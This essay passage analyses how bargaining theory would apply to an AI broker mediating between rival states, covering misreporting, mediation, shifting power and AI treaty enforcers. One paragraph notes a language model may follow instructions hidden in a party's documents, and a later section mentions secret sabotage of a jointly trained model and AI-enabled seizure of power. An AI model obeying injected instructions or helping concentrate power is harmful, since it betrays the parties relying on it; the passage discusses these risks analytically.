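A language model that drafts treaties would choose the options as it wrote, as CSIS's model did when it proposed a defence pact between Russia and Ukraine. A government that saw only the finished draft would not know which options the model had passed over. A broker could reduce this problem by letting each government add its own proposals and scoring them alongside the model's.

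Carter could also offer each side American commitments, not just a text. A Brookings chapter (2016) argues that Egypt and Israel would probably not have reached agreement by themselves, and that such commitments could change the benefits and risks for both. They make possible agreements that the parties could not reach alone. An AI broker has no aid budget or army, and a powerful government that supplied them would also influence which deals were possible.

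### Issues that states will not divide

Parties sometimes refuse to trade an issue at all. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Camp David II* (2000) contrasts Sinai, which was not sacred to Begin, with the West Bank, which was part of the historic Land of Israel and by then had more than 150,000 Israeli residents. According to the Washington Institute, when President Bill Clinton hosted Israeli and Palestinian leaders at Camp David that year, they came close to agreement on territory, but Yasser Arafat refused to compromise on Jerusalem and returned to a hero's welcome.

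In Brookings' *Let's Make a Deal*, the political scientist Shibley Telhami wrote that many of the American and Israeli negotiators assumed Arafat would accept Israeli sovereignty over Jerusalem's Old City in return for a state in most of the West Bank and all of Gaza, along with some control over Muslim holy sites and Arab neighbourhoods. Most specialists in Palestinian politics thought otherwise. A broker that scored land and sovereignty on one scale and added up the points would make the same assumption as the negotiators.

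Theorists usually handle indivisible prizes by allowing lotteries, but Rachmilevitch notes that parties may consider some issues too important to gamble on. Suppose a shrine is worth 2 to A and 3 to B, the land around it is worth 1 to each, and the states will neither share the shrine nor draw lots for it. The Nash solution gives B the shrine and A the land, for payoffs of 1 to A and 3 to B. If A then declares that it will sign nothing without the shrine, and the broker excludes the deals A has ruled out, the Nash solution gives A the shrine and B the land, for payoffs of 2 to A and 1 to B. If B also makes this declaration, no deal is left.

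A broker should not automatically accept a government's word that an issue is non-negotiable. But if it ignores a sincere declaration, it will propose deals that the government could never sign. Fearon doubted that indivisible issues explain many wars, because states can usually link issues or pay each other. A broker might also split a dispute over a holy site into legal title, policing, access and upkeep, which the two sides may value differently. This can reveal deals that neither side had considered, but it is not neutral if one side holds that sovereignty over the site cannot be divided.

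### What payoffs leave out

The economist John Roemer was the first to emphasise that bargaining theory relies on welfarism, the assumption that only an agreement's payoffs matter. De Clippel's *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (2009) illustrates this reliance with five problems that have the same set of feasible payoffs and the same disagreement point. An efficient and symmetric rule must give each party a payoff of 2 in all five.

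In one problem, two risk-neutral people share $4, and each gets $2. In a second, one person could get up to $16 and the other up to $4, and a payoff of 2 each means a coin toss that gives them $8 and $2 on average. In a third, the first person is risk-averse, and the same payoffs might mean $4 for the first person and $2 for the second, for certain. In a fourth, they share four apples and four bananas. Equal payoffs look like equal treatment in the first problem, but it is much harder to say why they should be the fair result in all four.

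De Clippel claims only that there is no straightforward argument for welfarism, not that it gives bad answers. He restates Nash's axioms in terms of the agreements themselves and recovers the Nash solution by adding a requirement that preferences about impossible agreements should not affect the result. The same approach supports the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution only when the parties bargain over more than one good. So a broker can defend the Nash solution without assuming welfarism from the start, but the solution still doesn't account for how each side came to hold what it has.

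The formula depends only on payoffs, which matters more for states than for people sharing fruit. If one dispute is over ten captured aircraft and another is over ten prisoners of war, and the payoffs are the same, the formula would propose the same division, although the prisoners have a right to go home. The broker could exclude every deal that violates someone's rights before applying the formula. This is probably the best available answer, but it can change the division of everything else. If B's most profitable deals all involve expelling villagers, excluding those deals lowers B's ideal payoff, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives B less of the remaining surplus.

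A two-party feasible set also leaves out anyone who is not a party. The Camp David list included Palestinian rights and the future of the West Bank, but only Israel and Egypt assigned points. According to FIU, Sadat knew that Egypt alone could not negotiate a substantive agreement on Palestinian self-determination. Adjusted Winner would still have recorded Palestinian rights as a 20-point win for Egypt.

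## How states would misreport and arm

Nash assumed that each bargainer knows the other's preferences. A broker between rival states would have to ask the two governments for theirs, and a government that knows the broker's formula can work out which answers would get it the best deal.

### Lying to a known formula

In the division example, the Nash solution gives B a third of the gas field because B is risk-averse. If B claimed to value each additional slice equally, the broker would treat the two states as identical and give each half, raising B's true payoff from 0.58 to 0.71. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the same lie raises B's share from 0.38 to a half. B only has to misreport its attitude to risk, which nobody outside its cabinet can observe.

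Kıbrıs analyzes a game of this kind, in which each side chooses what to claim. The table shows B's share under the Nash solution.

| | B claims that its payoff equals its share | B claims the square root of its share |
|---|---|---|
| A claims that its payoff equals its share | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A claims the square root of its share | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Each state does better by claiming not to mind risk, whatever the other claims. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, proved that under the Nash solution a party's best claim is always the least risk-averse one it is allowed to make. If the parties are dividing one good and neither may claim to enjoy risk, they end up with equal shares.

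Once both states lie, the Nash solution becomes an equal split, which a broker could have proposed without asking either state anything. B recovers the share it would have lost through its caution, but the broker no longer learns that B is cautious. If the field's revenue is uncertain, the broker therefore has no reason to propose that A insure B, even though both could gain.

The equal split also depends on the ban on claiming to enjoy risk. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) lifts the ban and has the parties toss a coin for everything when their claims together make some gambles better for both than a definite division. Any efficient division that both prefer to this toss can then be stable. In the division example, B could get anywhere from a quarter to half of the field, and a state that commits to its claim first can choose whichever end of the range it prefers.

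A broker could keep the ban on reporting risk-seeking preferences, as Gómez accepts an arbitrator might. But he points out that the ban favours the more risk-averse party, which has more room to lie. It would also stop a state from reporting its preferences truthfully when it has good reason to seek risk, for example because it needs 40 per cent of a river to supply its cities.

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules are even easier to exploit. A government can claim that its gains are all small or all large, and no choice it makes among gambles could disprove the claim.

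When the talks cover several issues, governments can also lie about which ones matter most to them. Suppose A and B use Adjusted Winner to settle their dispute over fishing grounds and pasture. If both are honest, A puts 75 points on the fishing grounds and 25 on the pasture, B does the reverse, and each gets the issue it prefers, worth 75 points. But if A knows B's points, it can put 26 on the fishing grounds and 74 on the pasture. A still wins the fishing grounds, and because it seems to have won very little, it also receives about a third of the pasture as compensation. B is left with about 50 points. If B also lies, putting 74 on the fishing grounds and 26 on the pasture, each state wins the issue it cares about less and gets 25 points.

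Each state would have made a different claim if it had foreseen the other's. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) looked for pairs of claims that neither party would want to change. For a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, he found that one such pair leads to the outcome a market would produce if both parties had equal budgets and spent them according to their true preferences.

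In the example, this market gives A the fishing grounds and B the pasture. The states can reach this division if both claim to value the two issues equally and the broker breaks the resulting ties in the way each prefers. Both solutions guarantee a party at least half of the largest gain it claims. So if B claims to value the issues equally, A can get at most one whole issue or an equivalent mixture, and its best choice is the fishing grounds.

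Under a mild restriction on preferences, Kıbrıs reports a similar result for every efficient rule that leaves no party worse off than it would be without an agreement. The axioms that distinguish these rules may therefore matter much less when both governments are skilled at lying.

### Rules under which honesty pays

A broker could instead choose an incentive-compatible rule, under which each government does best by telling the truth if it expects the other to do the same. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain why a designer can limit the search to such rules. For any negotiating procedure, and any pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, a broker could ask each side for its private information and go straight to the result those strategies would have produced. Neither side could gain by lying to this broker, because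 it could then have made the same gain by changing its strategy in the original procedure.

By the revelation principle in economics, if both governments know their own wishes from the start, interviews and extra rounds of talks can't achieve anything that a rule giving both governments reason to report honestly could not.

In the division example, a lottery can give B a reason to report honestly. Suppose B is equally likely to be the cautious state described above or a bold one whose payoff equals its share, and only B knows which. The broker lets B choose between a guaranteed third of the field and a coin toss for all of it. A cautious B prefers the third, which is worth 0.58 to it, so it would lose by claiming to be bold and getting the toss, which is worth 0.50. A bold B prefers the toss. Each kind of B gets the same payoff as under the Nash solution, and A loses nothing from the toss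 because it doesn't mind risk.

Roger Myerson built this requirement into a bargaining solution in 1979. He considered only incentive-compatible rules and chose the one that maximises a version of Nash's product, which includes a separate gain for each type a party might be, weighted by that type's probability. In the example, a cautious B gets 0.30 of the field for certain, and a bold B gets a 55 per cent chance of the whole field. A cautious B is then only just willing to tell the truth.

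In *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, Myerson (1984) later derived a different generalisation of the Nash solution, called the neutral bargaining solution, from three axioms, including a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

No government is likely to let a coin toss decide who gets a gas field. A broker could instead discourage misreporting with anything that a lying state would mind more than an honest one would, such as a delay or a risk that the talks will fail, but these do harm too.

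Claims about fallbacks are harder to control. Suppose B's war payoff is known to be 0.15, while A's is either 0.45 or 0.65, depending on the strength of its army, which only A knows. A formula that uses war payoffs as its baseline would give A 0.65 of the region in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so A would always claim to have the stronger of the two possible armies.

van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, studied cases like this, where both sides know that a deal is better than disagreement. They proved that if the payoffs from efficient deals add up to a fixed total, an incentive-compatible rule that always produces such a deal must give a party the same expected payoff whatever its fallback. In the example, A would have to get at least 0.65 even if its army were weak, because otherwise a strong A would refuse. The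 result holds even when one side's fallback is a clue to the other's, provided that every combination of fallbacks remains possible.

A broker can therefore reward a better fallback only if it sometimes lets the talks fail. Van Damme and Lang doubt that such a rule would last, because parties that had missed a good deal would have every reason to reopen the talks.

### The cost of private information

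Sometimes the parties don't know whether any deal is worth making. Suppose B owns an island that A wants to buy. Each government knows what the island is worth to itself and thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A sale creates a surplus whenever A values the island more than B does.

When state A might buy something from state B and each side's value for it is private, A has an incentive to understate its value and B to overstate its own. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no incentive-compatible rule can complete every mutually beneficial sale if both sides are free to stay out and no outsider contributes money. A rule that removed both incentives and still completed every such sale would have to pay B more than it collected from A.

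The rule that does best on average in this case, however capable the broker, completes the sale only if A's value exceeds B's by at least 1/4. It prevents 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable ones, so it still secures about 84 per cent of the possible gains. A simple procedure achieves this result. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if A's price is higher they trade at the average of the two. If the island is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, A's best strategy is to offer 0.48 and B's is to ask for 0.52, so the sale fails.

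An outside power could subsidise the sales so that every worthwhile one went through. But the subsidy would have to be at least 1/6, as much as the average gain from the sales, so it would achieve little. A broker maximising its own profit would complete a sale only when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least 1/2. These sales would produce half of the possible gains, and the broker would keep half of that. Neutrality between the two states therefore doesn't guarantee that a broker serves either of them well.

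The theorem does not apply when each side has only a few possible values for the object. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, and a fixed price of 2 completes every worthwhile sale. The 84 per cent figure comes from a case with one object, one price and evenly spread values, which is much simpler than a peace treaty. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, notes that economists have done little work on talks that combine several issues, payments and private information about each issue.

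*Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) reaches a more hopeful result by dropping the assumption that the parties know their own values from the start. In its model, a mediator meets each side privately and repeatedly, helps it discover what a settlement is worth to it, and proposes terms. This always allows an efficient settlement, unlike a single round of mediation. An AI broker could hold as many private meetings as the parties wanted, but a government that already knows what a settlement is worth to it would gain little from them.

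### Secrets about military strength

In *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) studied a mediator who carries messages between two sides and knows only what they tell it. They found that such a mediator cannot achieve any result the parties could not reach by talking directly, because the parties have the same reasons to lie to the mediator as to each other. Evidence from efforts to manage disputes between 1937 and 1985 supported their prediction that passing on information has no effect when the mediator has no source of its own.

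In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) explain that this result depends on what the secret is. If A's secret is its own cost of war, it doesn't affect what B would get by fighting, so a mediator gains nothing by keeping B uncertain. If the secret is A's military strength, it does affect what B would expect to get, so a mediator can influence what B will accept by controlling what B learns. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) showed that such a mediator can make peace more likely than direct talks can.

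Suppose two states dispute a region worth 1, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. Each state has a 40 per cent chance of having secretly armed. Two equally strong states are equally likely to win a war, and an armed state beats an unarmed one three times in four. War is therefore worth 0.4 on average to each state if they are equally strong, but 0.6 to the armed state and 0.2 to the unarmed one if only one has armed.

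If the broker believed the states' reports and used war as the baseline, it would give an armed state 0.7 of the region against an unarmed one and split the region equally in all other cases. Every unarmed state would then claim to be armed, so the broker would always propose an equal split. An armed state would refuse its half, because it would expect 0.52 from war.

Under the formulas of Meirowitz and colleagues, the best mediator hears each side's report in private and then does the following:

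- If neither state is armed, it proposes an equal split.
- If one state is armed, it proposes 0.6 for that state three times in four and an equal split otherwise.
- If both are armed, it proposes an equal split three times in eight. Otherwise it ends the talks and the states fight.

An armed state that receives a proposal for an equal split can't tell whether its rival is armed. The mediator makes this proposal at rates that make the two possibilities equally likely, so war is worth 0.5 on average, no more than the split offers, and the state accepts. An unarmed state has no reason to pretend to be armed, because the mediator might then walk away and leave it to fight an armed rival. The chance of war is 16 per cent without talks, 13 per cent with the best direct talks and 10 per cent with this mediator.

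### Talks and the decision to arm

These figures are based on a fixed 40 per cent chance of arming, but states may arm more often if they expect talks to prevent war. Meirowitz and colleagues therefore model each state as first deciding in secret whether to arm. The table continues the example with an arming cost of 0.06 and direct talks that settle one in nine disputes between two armed states.

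| | Chance of war if each state arms 40% of the time | Chance that each state arms once it expects the talks | Resulting chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 16% | 40% | 16% |
| Direct talks | 14% | 45% | 18% |
| Confidential mediation | 10% | 36% | 11% |

Without a mediator, arming is worth its cost in this example only if an armed state's risk of war is no more than 40 per cent. Direct talks lower that risk, so states arm more often until it returns to 40 per cent. More states are then armed and face the same risk, so war becomes more likely overall. A mediator avoids this because it gives an unarmed state better terms without improving the prospects of an armed one.

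Meirowitz and colleagues also prove that a mediator who cares only about settling the dispute at hand discourages arming as well as one instructed to discourage it, if neither mediator has inside information or money to offer. The comparison with direct talks requires an intermediate arming cost, which in this example means between 0.05 and about 0.067. The range is narrow, so the result is better evidence that talks can encourage arming than that they usually do.

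The mediator also has to be willing to end talks without a deal. Once arming has fallen to 36 per cent, it does so in more than four out of five disputes between two armed states, although an equal split would leave both better off than war. If it always proposed the split, unarmed states would start claiming to be armed. Gianluca Esposito, an official at the Council of Europe with experience of international mediation, told the researchers that mediators understand the importance of a credible threat to quit. The result still holds if there is a small chance that the mediator cannot quit or that the parties renegotiate afterwards.

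### What an AI broker changes

A threat to quit might be easier to carry out for a software broker than for a diplomat. The broker could run on secure hardware, a processor that shields its data even from the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Both governments could inspect the program beforehand, confirm that it was the one running, and submit their secrets knowing that only the proposal would come out. This would help provide the confidentiality and fixed rules that Meirowitz and colleagues' mediator needs.

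Secure hardware cannot ensure that governments report truthfully, because they can lie over an encrypted channel as easily as to an envoy. The hardware itself may not be secure enough, since researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors, often with physical access to the machine. The two states would have to agree on who made the machine and where to keep it. The broker's operators might also refuse to let it end talks when one more proposal could prevent a war.

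An AI broker could also check reports against evidence such as satellite images, procurement records or sensor data. *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020) argues that mediators who know a conflict and its combatants well are less vulnerable to misrepresentation, and Fey and Ramsay's result applies only to a mediator without information of its own. The 2020 paper is about experienced diplomats, but a system that could read both sides' classified files might know more than any of them. It could confirm that a state has the missiles it claims, but it would struggle to confirm that the state has no others, and no document would settle how many deaths the government would accept.

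Accurate checks can also encourage arming. Suppose the broker in the example could verify which states had armed and used war as the baseline. There would be no wars, because both states would prefer every proposal to fighting. But arming would bring a state an extra 0.2 of the region for a cost of 0.06, so both would always arm. Each would end up with 0.44 after paying for its weapons, compared with 0.47 under the mediator that relies on reports. Even if the broker offered an armed state only the 0.6 it could get by fighting, arming would still bring an extra 0.1, which is more than it costs.

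Repeated dealings give a broker another way to discourage exaggeration. If two states expected to bring it 30 disputes of similar size, the broker could let each state call only ten of them vital. A government would then have reason to save the label for the disputes it cared about most. This could work for fishing quotas and overflight rights, but it is much less useful for a war that happens once.

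Repetition also helps governments that want to cheat. A government with a copy of the broker's program could simulate thousands of negotiations to find the lie that would benefit it most. An incentive-compatible rule would protect against this only if the designers' assumptions about what each government expects of the other were roughly right.

A government might also target the model rather than the formula. A language model that reads documents from both sides may follow instructions hidden in them or favor the side that writes more persuasively. The designers could limit the damage by using the model only to turn each side's documents into numbers and having a fixed formula choose the deal. But each government would then correct only the numbers that hurt it.

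### Parties who do not calculate

These results assume that governments calculate well and expect their rivals to do the same, but real negotiators often don't. In the laboratory, players respond less to their fallbacks than the formulas predict, and governments might similarly be more truthful with a broker than the theory predicts. If both governments in the island example named their true values, every worthwhile sale would go through.

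But if only A is honest, it offers exactly what the island is worth to it, and B, knowing this, chooses the asking price that serves it best. Sales then secure about 89 per cent of the possible gains, more than when both sides misreport. B gets three quarters of the gains secured, and A gets roughly half of what it would have got by shading its offer too. A broker that relied on honesty would therefore favour the less honest government, and neither side could easily tell in advance which that was. Governments that already consult AI systems about their negotiating positions will also find it easier to work out how to misreport.

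## Shifting power and how long an agreement lasts

A treaty that gives A 0.75 of the disputed region and B 0.25 is based on A's 70 per cent chance of winning a war. Suppose B's economy grows and A's chance falls to 40 per cent, while the costs of war stay the same. War is then worth 0.35 to A and 0.45 to B, so B would do better by fighting than by keeping its 0.25. A broker that ran the formula again would give A 0.45 and B 0.55.

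If A expects B to reopen the treaty from a stronger position, A may decide to fight while it still has the advantage.

### When a declining state attacks

A commitment problem arises when a party cannot bind itself to honour a deal once its power has grown. Fearon traced preventive wars to this problem in 1995, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when it makes war unavoidable. Powell thought hidden information explains too little about why wars happen. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually know each other's strength well, yet they often go on fighting. Britain went to war in 1939 after it had become more certain of Hitler's aims. Even a broker that knew both governments' secrets could therefore fail to prevent some wars.

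Suppose the region yields 1 every year, a war would settle its ownership for good, and A's chance of winning will drop to 40 per cent next year. A can expect 0.65 a year if it attacks now, so B has to offer at least as much to keep the peace. B can offer the whole region this year, but it can credibly promise A only 0.55 a year after that, because B could then get 0.45 by fighting and would not settle for less. If A gives each year's payoff 95 per cent of the weight of the year before, B's best credible offer is worth about 0.57 a year on average, so A does better by attacking.

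Powell's general condition for a breakdown, with payoffs per year and δ for the weight on next year's payoff, is

δ × (B's war payoff next year) − (B's war payoff now) > 1 − (A's war payoff now + B's war payoff now)

The left side measures how far power shifts towards B in one period, and the right side is the surplus that peace would save. Here the left side is about 0.28 and the right side is 0.20. For very patient states, with δ close to 1, the left side is 0.30. Both states would still prefer some deals to war, such as giving A 0.75 for ever, but B cannot commit to them.

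The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the same shift took ten years, B could let A have the whole region for those ten years and 0.55 of it afterwards. That is worth about 0.73 a year to A, more than it would get by attacking, and B would do better to wait than to fight early.

Powell argued that the same mechanism explains some wars in which the balance of power seems steady. Suppose attacking first adds f to a state's chance of winning, and being attacked first subtracts f. A will then refrain from attacking only if its share is at least 0.65 + f, and B only if A's share is at most 0.85 − f. If f is more than 0.10, no division satisfies both. A state that waits for the broker's next proposal gives its rival the chance to strike first, so the talks themselves shift power.

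Powell also disagreed with Fearon's view that an indivisible prize could leave the states with no deal that both preferred to war. He argued that a lottery with the same odds as the war would always be better for both, because it avoids the losses of fighting. The problem is that the loser may fight anyway. Powell compared the lottery to arbitration of a contract dispute, which saves money only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. A broker could run a fair lottery for an island and still fail to prevent a war if the loser refused to accept the result.

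Rivalries inside a government can create the problem too. Suppose A's ruling faction keeps four fifths of whatever A has while it is in power and one fifth if it loses power. It has an even chance of staying in power after a treaty, but an 80 per cent chance after a victory. In a simple version of Powell's model, the faction would refuse any treaty that gave A less than about 0.88 of the region, while B would rather fight than give A more than 0.85. A broker that treated A as a single party would calculate a surplus of 0.20 but could not explain why the talks failed.

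### Deals that change the balance

Handing over land can change each side's odds of winning a future war. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory. In each round one state demands a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The land each state held in the previous round determines its chance of winning, so each division also sets the disagreement point for the next round.

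Fearon found that a threatened state makes the first concession rather than fight, as long as the territory is divisible, neither state enjoys risk, and a small transfer of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The stronger state takes small slices, each just small enough that accepting it is as good for the other state as fighting. Where this ends depends on how much land matters in war. If extra land adds little to a state's chances, the two states settle at a stable division almost wherever they start. If it adds a lot, the state that starts with less ends up with nothing or almost nothing.

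A broker that kept rerunning a formula with war as the baseline could produce the same two patterns. Suppose each state begins with half the region and an even chance of winning a war. If each additional tenth of the region raises a state's chance by 5 percentage points, A's award rises from 0.55 to 0.575 and levels off at 0.60. If each tenth adds 20 points, A's award goes from 0.55 to 0.65 to 0.85, and then to the whole region. The formula would treat the two states symmetrically each time, and A's only advantage would be its lower cost of war. In the second case, B would probably reject the first award, because war at even odds is worth 0.35 a year to B, more than a patient B could expect from the series of awards. B would prefer the concessions to war only if they were small and well spaced.

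Peace is less secure if one piece of land abruptly changes the odds of winning a war, as a mountain pass or a river crossing might. Powell's examples of such land are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. In Fearon's model, even a small jump in the odds can lead very patient states to war. Powell attributed this to the assumption that states suffer a war's losses only once, so the losses hardly matter over a long future. If fighting instead destroys a fifth of the region's value for good, war requires a jump of at least 25 percentage points. A broker can sometimes separate the land from its military use, as the limits on Egyptian forces in Sinai did.

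### Four ways to write the terms

A broker can respond to shifting power by fixing the terms permanently, recalculating them on set dates, tying them to a measure of power, or settling before anyone knows how power will shift. In the table's example, A's chance of winning a war is 70 per cent now and is equally likely to stay there or fall to 40 per cent next year, and the broker splits the gains from avoiding war equally.

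| Design | A's share if its chance stays at 70% | A's share if its chance falls to 40% | Who would then rather fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at today's award | 0.75 | 0.75 | B, if A's chance falls |
| Recalculated on set dates | 0.75 | 0.45 from the next date | B, until that date |
| Tied to measured power | 0.75 | 0.45 | Neither, if the measure is accurate |
| Settled once, before the shift is known | 0.60 | 0.60 | A if its chance stays the same, B if it falls |

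If A is patient, it would prefer to attack today under all four, because it expects 0.65 a year from war now and at most 0.60 from any of them. The equal split causes part of this problem. If the treaty gave A 0.85 when its chance of winning held and 0.55 when it fell, A would expect 0.70 and B 0.30, and neither would want to fight now or later.

Fixed terms can survive a modest shift in power, in this example up to 10 percentage points either way. If A's chance of winning were to fall to 55 per cent, the formula would give A a share of 0.75 today and 0.60 after the fall, and neither would last as a permanent term. A broker that knew this in advance could do better by fixing A's share between 0.65 and 0.70, which both states would prefer to war before and after the change.

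Fixed terms can also fail even if power doesn't shift, when both states have to stay armed to protect them. A gains 0.10 a year from the treaty compared with war, so if A had to spend more than that on deterring B, it would rather try to remove the threat. Powell cites a 1953 letter to the secretary of state in which President Eisenhower worried that an endless effort to deter the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

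Recalculating the terms when power shifts removes B's reason to fight, but it means A can expect worse terms once it declines. Suppose A's decline is certain, the broker will rerun the formula when it happens, and A again discounts the future by 5 per cent a year. A would accept these terms only if the decline were at least 22 years away. If B instead gave A the whole region until the decline and 0.55 of it afterwards, A would accept if the decline were at least five years away. A broker that recalculates terms therefore has to compensate the declining state in advance, which an equal split of each period's surplus doesn't do. Recalculating on fixed dates would also give both governments a reason to buy weapons shortly before each date.

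Terms tied to measured power work best when neither state knows which way power will move. If A's chance of winning a war is equally likely to rise to 90 per cent or fall to 50 per cent, the fixed award fails in both cases, while the tied award gives A 0.95 or 0.55, an average of 0.75. But the treaty would have to name a measure of power, such as numbers of missiles, and each state would then build more of whatever the treaty counted. New leaders and changes in public opinion can also lead a party to break its word, according to *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war ceasefire agreements*.

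### Settling while the fallback is uncertain

Myerson's condition on the timing of a deal, which only utilitarian rules meet, concerned uncertainty about which agreements are possible. But in the war example, the states know what they are dividing, and only the disagreement point is uncertain. *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Thomson and Chun, 1990) and *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points* (Chun and Thomson, 1990) study this case. One of their conditions, disagreement-point concavity, requires that no party expect to lose by settling at once on the basis of the average disagreement point.

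In the war example, waiting gives A either 0.75 or 0.45, an average of 0.60, and settling early also gives it 0.60. The two are equal because every efficient division lies on a straight line. Chun and Thomson's paper on the Nash solution requires settling early to give each party exactly the average of the later deals, but only in cases like this, where waiting would waste nothing. Together with efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and some technical conditions, this requirement leads to the Nash solution without the disputed axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. This gives the Nash solution a second defence, which suits a broker between states whose relative power is uncertain.

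The defence does not cover every case. In the gas field example, B's payoff is the square root of its share. Suppose there is an even chance that B finds another supplier worth 0.4 to it if the talks fail. Under the Nash solution, settling early gives A 0.580 and B 0.648, while waiting gives them 0.570 and 0.652 on average, so B would slightly prefer to wait. The condition also doesn't single out the Nash solution. The family of solutions called linear in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) includes the egalitarian solution as well, so a broker needs a further axiom to choose between the two.

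These axioms do not make a treaty last, either. An early settlement that gives A 0.60 and B 0.40 is fair by both states' expectations when they sign it. But if A's chance of winning then stays at 70 per cent, A would rather fight for an expected 0.65 than keep 0.60. If it falls, B would rather fight for an expected 0.45 than keep 0.40. The treaty fails in either case unless something enforces it.

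### What has made peace last

The first ceasefire in the Arab–Israeli war of 1948 failed within three months, while the next lasted for years. In *Scraps of Paper*, Fortna (2003) examined whether the content of agreements helps to explain such differences or whether agreements merely reflect how likely war was anyway. She used hazard analysis, a statistical method that estimates how the risk of renewed war varies with the features of each case, and controlled for other influences on that risk, including how decisive the victory was, how heavy the war's losses were and how strong the two sides were.

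Peace tended to last longer under stronger agreements. Demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from third parties, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all helped. The bargaining model suggests that a demilitarised zone may help by reducing the advantage of attacking first, and a guarantee by giving a state more to lose if it breaks the treaty. *Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna, 2004) found that peacekeepers significantly improved the chance that peace would last, after accounting for where governments tend to send them.

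Evidence from civil wars points the same way. Walter reports in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that negotiation ended 55 per cent of interstate wars but only 20 per cent of civil wars between 1940 and 1990. Civil-war talks always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the treaty, and usually failed otherwise. Outsiders may prefer to guarantee treaties that already look likely to succeed, so this contrast probably overstates the effect of their guarantees. The evidence also comes from factions that have to share one country, which makes disarming more dangerous for them than for two states separated by a border.

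Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that monitoring and penalties can help but argue that an agreement's strength does not fully explain how long it lasts. They found that ceasefires reached under third-party pressure were significantly more likely to fail. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (2019) reports that other studies have found no such effect. It suggests that outside pressure makes belligerents accept terms that do not fully reflect what they could expect from fighting, giving at least one of them a reason to revise the terms later.

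The same threat can pressure a state to sign a treaty and, if it stays in place afterward, guarantee that treaty. Suppose a powerful country threatens sanctions that would lower A's war payoff from 0.65 to 0.45, and A accepts an equal split of the region. If the country keeps the threat in place for as long as the treaty lasts, A has no reason to fight. If it loses interest once A has signed, war is again worth 0.65 to A, and the treaty is in danger. A broker with a powerful sponsor could easily get signatures on an even split, but the treaty would last only as long as the sponsor stayed interested.

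### AI as the enforcer

*Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative essay, argues that AI systems in control of weapons could enforce treaties between rivals, and that their enforcement would not lapse as a sponsor's can when it loses interest. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when one power threatens to overtake another. With an AI enforcer, a declining state would not have to fear that its rival would later break the treaty. The essay cites the American states as one precedent, because they created an enforcer over themselves when they federated.

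In the war example, an enforcer of this kind would make a treaty giving A 0.75 and B 0.25 workable even if both states knew that A's chance of winning would fall to 40 per cent. B would have reason to sign because otherwise A would attack, leaving B with 0.15.

The essay considers two ways this could go wrong before any treaty exists. Governments might forbid their systems to bargain, or the systems might be unable to verify one another. Inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, doesn't show how it will behave, and one side could secretly sabotage a successor that both sides had trained. The essay argues that verification only has to be good enough to make the deal better than the alternative, and that the systems could inspect each other's weights or hold them in joint custody. That is a reasonable standard, but no such system has yet enforced anything between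 states. Handing over the weapons would itself shift power, and doing it in large steps could expose the state that disarmed first in the way Powell describes.

If the enforcer did work, the division would depend heavily on when the states signed. The essay concedes that the settlement would serve whoever held power at the time, and that leaders with loyal AI systems could take everyone else's share and make the result permanent. In the war example, B would be held to 0.25 long after it could have claimed 0.55, so a broker that chose the signing date could change B's share by 0.30.

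An enforcer could also hold both states to a treaty whose division changes over time. With the same 5 per cent discounting, A would accept 0.75 for ten years and about 0.58 from then on, since that is worth as much to it as attacking today. B would gain something from its growth, though less than it could get by threatening war. According to the essay, states will probably prefer permanent settlements, but parties who value a flexible future could leave some matters open.

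Commenters on the essay objected that it neglects what happens before the enforcer is ready. They argued that as the stakes rise, the fear of losing becomes intolerable and "the situation ends in fire". They also asked whether AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the danger of one side taking everything. The essay accepts that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but predicts that higher stakes will also increase the pressure to negotiate. Powell's condition supports the objectors on one point. A shift that B could have offset over ten years leads to war if it happens in one year, and a promise of future enforcement doesn't help A until the enforcer exists.

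Slowing the shift in power is another option. Goldstein argues that AI capabilities may grow in sudden jumps, especially if AI systems improve themselves, and proposes capping the gains. He is concerned with war between AI systems and humanity, but a cap would also help two states that expected AI to change their relative strength. The cap would not have to stop all change, since in the war example a patient A could accept a fixed treaty as long as its chance of winning never fell below 50 per cent.

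*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with such a cap. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned the largest AI training runs, monitored smaller ones and tracked AI chips. The limits would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues warn that advances in AI capabilities or methods would make the treaty less effective.

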